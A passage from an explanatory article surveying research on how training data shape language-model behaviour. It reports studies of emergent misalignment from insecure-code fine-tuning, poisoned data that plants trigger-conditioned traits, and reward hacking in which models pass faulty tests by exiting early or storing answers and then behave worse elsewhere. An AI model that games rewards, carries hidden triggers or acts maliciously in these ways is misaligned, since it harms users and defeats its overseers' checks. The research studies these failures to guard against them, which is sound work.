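Language models trained from scratch are therefore a severe test. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The models were trained on problems that multiply and then add, and tested on problems that add and then multiply. When the researchers traced the derivative through all 30,518 steps of the smaller model's training, it grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting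 the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, indistinguishable from chance.

Predictions were far better over short stretches of training. Tracing only the 100 steps after each of four checkpoints of the larger model gave correlations of at least 0.86, and at least 0.99 in three of the four cases. The lowest correlation came from the stretch in which the model was just beginning to solve the test problems.

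### When the effect of an example changes sign

An example's effect can also depend on the stage of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of various animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. Early in training, the "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, the same example made learning about sparrows harder, because the network had to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example showed the same reversal. A single score for the whole run can hide such effects, because early help and later harm may cancel out.

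The same study found that influence often peaks while a network is moving from one solution to another, which it explains using singular learning theory. The earlier example of a simple and a complex solution shows why an estimate based on a slope can fail at such times. Removing 11,000 of about 681,000 examples at random would take the odds from 22,000 to one in favour of the complex solution to roughly even. But extrapolating from the tiny slope at 681,000 examples would give the simple solution a probability of only about 0.05% instead of 50%. An influence function describes the model's current solution and provides little information about another one nearby. This also matters for fine-tuning, where small datasets sometimes cause large shifts in behaviour.

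### Single examples and kinds of data

Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. In the arithmetic experiments, changing the random choices, the batch size or the optimiser produced an almost unrelated ranking of the same blocks of text, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Whether a particular passage helps or harms therefore seems to depend mostly on the details of the run.

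Patterns across kinds of data were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and this excess also appeared in other runs. To test what each kind of data contributed overall, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed one kind at a time and continued training the larger model. Without the worked examples, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. Removing computer code or verbal explanations made little difference. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have helped partly by teaching the format.

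The short-stretch scores ranked the four kinds of arithmetic data in the same order as the damage that removing each kind did to the loss on the test problems. A random ordering of four kinds would match one time in 24, so this is promising but not yet strong evidence that such scores can predict the effect of removing a whole category.

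## What happens to behaviour when the training data are changed

In the arithmetic experiments, removing the worked examples left a small model unable to solve one kind of problem. Developers also want to influence how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives people. Several groups have altered training data and measured how the models then behaved. Their results help show when someone who knows the data could have predicted the behaviour, and when the data only help explain it afterwards.

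### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A language model trained on such text might behave the same way when told in a prompt that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

Researchers trained four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary text, and another received ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then gave every model 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671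 of the dilemmas, but not the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is expected if behaviour follows the training data. The fall from 40% to 6% is more impressive, because the tendency spread to dilemmas that the documents did not cover. However, a model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first model may have had no strong tendency either way. The sizes of the effects would have been hard to predict. Good examples lowered the score by 36 points, while the same amount of bad examples raised it by only 6.

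All four models then received the same further training on conversations and human-style preferences. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had received the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The further training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25. But the model that had received the bad examples now chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. After seeing this result, Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to remove later.

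The order of the data may have mattered too. A model that received the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining scored 15.2% after the later training, compared with 13.2% for one that received about eleven times as many throughout pretraining. If a tendency simply grew with the amount of data demonstrating it, as Quintin Pope expected, the difference should have been larger. But each condition had only one model, so the two-point gap could be due to chance.

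### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text instead of adding it. They wanted to release a model whose parameters anyone could download without also releasing knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics, which removed about 8% of the pretraining set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and restored the harmless ones.

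The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on other subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data. We would expect this from the manifold picture when the missing facts are isolated. A model can't work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment by blending the results of others, the way it can interpolate between two angles of a handwritten digit.

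Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data had a more lasting effect than suppressing it afterwards. Developers usually try suppression, which an attacker can typically undo with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. They had to learn the knowledge from the beginning, whereas suppressed knowledge is still in the parameters and only has to be made accessible again.

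Filtering didn't stop the models from using hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. Their general ability to read and reason came from the rest of the corpus, and it applied to the filtered topics too. So removing data predictably changed what the models could recall, but had a much smaller effect on what they could do with a search engine.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

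Betley and colleagues then ran a control experiment with the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Models trained on this version behaved normally on unrelated questions, as did models trained on secure code. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. They suggested that the teaching request gives the assistant a harmless reason to write insecure code, whereas the original examples fit a malicious assistant.

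Someone who pictured the examples as points on a surface could have predicted that fine-tuning would change answers about code, but probably not answers about history or medicine. The one-step update formula allows such distant effects when two answers depend on the same parts of the network. Giordani (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) compared the gradients from the two datasets in one layer of another model. Gradients were often similar within a dataset, but often at right angles or opposed between datasets, even though the answers were identical. He subtracted an average before comparing them, which can make two groups look more opposed than they are. Even so, the request clearly affects what a model learns from the answer.

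The teaching version wasn't completely harmless either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on it, then asked them ordinary questions within a prompt about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.3% of the time.

### A shared direction for bad characters

A large model has enough spare capacity to learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour, so it does not have to become broadly malicious to fit the insecure code examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes an explanation for why training produces the broader change.

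Researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features had become more active after fine-tuning, and the researchers called the most important one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on the words of morally dubious characters. When they added this feature to the internal activity of the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. Subtracting it from the internal activity of the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

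On this account, pretraining on many kinds of writing gives a model internal directions that represent many kinds of character. Insecure code without a warning is more likely to come from a malicious character than a helpful one. Strengthening the malicious direction therefore lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples, but also changes the model's answers on other subjects. Either a narrow or a broad change would fit the fine-tuning examples, but the directions already in the model make the broad one more likely. A defender of the data view can fairly reply that the characters came from the pretraining data.

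Giordani prefers a simpler explanation, in which fine-tuning wears away earlier alignment training and the original behaviour returns. In one of his examples, the misaligned model assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer as the pretrained model did. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice also caused broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation in that case.

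The persona feature also gives some warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad examples, it became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers had to fine-tune the model before they could measure the feature, so this method detects a change early rather than predicting it from the dataset.

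A dataset's subject can be a poor guide to how fine-tuning on it will change a model's behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated persona features in four open models. These included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples, or some habit of machine-written prose, mattered as well as their meaning.

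### Forecasting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that connects behaviour on the subject of the fine-tuning data with behaviour on other subjects. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about cooking, home repairs and other topics. The rates roughly followed

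Φ⁻¹(p′) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the rate on the training subject and p′ the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If α is −1 and β is 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time gives unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to 34%.

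Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of weight decay mostly moved models along the same line. The line also gave useful predictions for models left out of the fit, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy (excessive flattery). Before making such predictions, however, researchers must fine-tune other models on the same kind of data to find α and β.

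The slope also depends on which layers are trained. For medical advice and home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 60% of the time with the steeper slope and 40% with the shallower one. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

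*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that one round of fine-tuning can broaden the effects of the next, so the same dataset may affect a wider range of behaviour in a model that has already been fine-tuned.

### Old birds and fishing trips

Later experiments produced odder effects from harmless-looking data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the model began to answer questions on other subjects like someone from the 19th century. Another dataset contained 90 harmless questions, each requesting an unusual answer format, with answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on this dataset mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they then requested that format, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

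The persona account describes these results well, since one character explains all the answers. It is less useful for predicting them. Old bird names would also suit a modern historian of ornithology, so we can't tell from the list of names which character a model will adopt.

Mixing in ordinary data can confine a behaviour to particular prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the training data were 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, less than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the prompt asked the model to format its answer as code.

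The manifold picture fits this case better. The ordinary examples kept most of the surface in place, and behaviour changed mainly for prompts that resembled the bad examples. But the answers were not blends of the training answers, because the training set contained recipes and no bad advice about boredom.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which the training data have no visible link to the behaviour they produce, whereas a reader can see what links the bird names to the 19th century. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the original model, on the rest.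 In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues traced this to the shared starting point. The one-step update formula shows roughly why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount d. At any input x, the teacher's output then exceeds the student's by about ∇f(x) · d. If the student takes one step towards the teacher's output, its parameters change by

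Δw ≈ η (∇f(x) · d) ∇f(x).

The inner product of this change with d shows whether the student moves towards the teacher. It equals η(∇f(x) · d)², which can't be negative, so copying the teacher's output never moves the student in the opposite direction to d, whatever x is about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular answer, such as the favourite animal, will change noticeably. The argument also doesn't apply to a student whose parameters are far from the teacher's.

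Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer doesn't require models to share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues had seen no transfer between models with independent starting points, but Tang and colleagues ran many more trials. They compared students with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal.

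| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The transfer is therefore far stronger when the teacher and student have closely matched starting points, but it can happen without a close match. In another version of the experiment, students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token instead of from numbers, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

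Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, these random lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer. Much of the transfer therefore came from how often each number appeared, although no human reader would connect those frequencies with an animal.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In one of their tests, a student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt. They saw transfer only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, and not when they adjusted all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when all the parameters were adjustable, as did Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) in *Subliminal Steering*.

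Morgulis and Hewitt biased the teacher by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. Using only the number lists and an unbiased copy of the model, they recovered a direction close to the original. The lists contained the information, but extracting it required the model. Subliminal learning is therefore strong evidence against the claim that data alone determine a model's behaviour, since training on the same numbers can change one model's favourite animal and barely affect another's. It also means that even careful reading of a dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it.

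### Clean data that strengthen a poisoned set

Adding good examples to a dataset can strengthen the effect of a few bad ones instead of diluting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this. The researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

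Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so longer training didn't explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

A two-parameter model like the one used earlier shows how this can happen. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ stands for the number task, x₂ for the name Michael, and f for the tendency to answer in German. The task fills most of each prompt and the name is one word, so let a poisoned example be the input (3, 1) with label 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, because the task and the name appear in it together. The smallest pair is (0.3, 0.1), which gives an output of only 0.1 for an ordinary question that mentions Michael, the input (0, 1). A clean example is the input (3, 0) with label 0. Adding it forces the task's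 weight to zero, so the only exact fit is (0, 1), and the output for the ordinary question rises to 1.

Clarke and colleagues worked out a similar model for larger datasets. With n poisoned and m clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when a prompt mentions Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)).

Here a and c measure how strongly training resists giving weight to the task and to the name, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The values a = 50 and c = 1,500 are illustrative. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the share is 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If q is 0, the share stays at 3%. In the experiment with number lists, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did eliminate the effect.

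The same thing happened in a small network trained on MNIST digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it classified 60.5% of those test images as 7.

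These results fit the view that data matter most, since changing the dataset changed the behaviour drastically. But they rule out the idea that each example makes a fixed contribution and these simply add up. A developer who tested the 5,000 poisoned lists separately would have found them harmless. The explanation doesn't cover a second model, Gemma, which learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. It also leaves out the optimiser, although replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent stopped Gemma from learning the trait.

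### When the model's own attempts are the data

In all these experiments except the test of hazardous knowledge in prompts, someone could have inspected the training set before training. Reinforcement learning is different because the training data are the model's own attempts at a task, so they depend on its current parameters, the prompt and the rule that scores each attempt.

A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied what else such a model learns. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program could fail these tests, but the model could pass them by ending the program before they ran or by storing the expected answers. The prompt hinted at these tricks.

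In this kind of training, the model's behaviour affects the data it is trained on next. Suppose the model tries a high-scoring trick in 1% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that the trick appears at least once. If it does, training rewards it and it becomes more common in the next batch. If it doesn't, training can't reward it. Small differences in how the model starts can therefore lead to quite different training data.

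In runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated on nearly all attempts. As it cheated more, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for a crime to gain influence. In runs where it never learned to cheat, bad behaviour did not increase in this way. In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny kept the same problems but removed the loopholes, and these models stayed better behaved. The design of the reward determined which data the model produced, and therefore what it learned.

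Wang and colleagues had found a similar spread when they rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice or insecure code. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written answers. They took the spread as a sign that the malicious persona was already present and easy to strengthen.

In the teaching control, the request made the insecure code innocent, so a prompt might do the same for cheating. Jose and Stastny added a prompt during training that described reward hacking as acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other behaviour was about as good as that of models that had never cheated. People who knew about the teaching control could have predicted this, and researchers had proposed the method, called inoculation prompting, partly for such reasons.

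The method isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny cite another group that saw no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can trigger bad behaviour if it appears again after training. In one test with GPT-4.1, the prompt led to misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on GPT-4.1's own. Data that a model generates itself may do less damage, perhaps because they already fit what the model does under that prompt.

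Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. In interviews the model now approved of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never received the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character instead of replacing it. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did steer the model as intended, and the model had no earlier link between cheating and those views.
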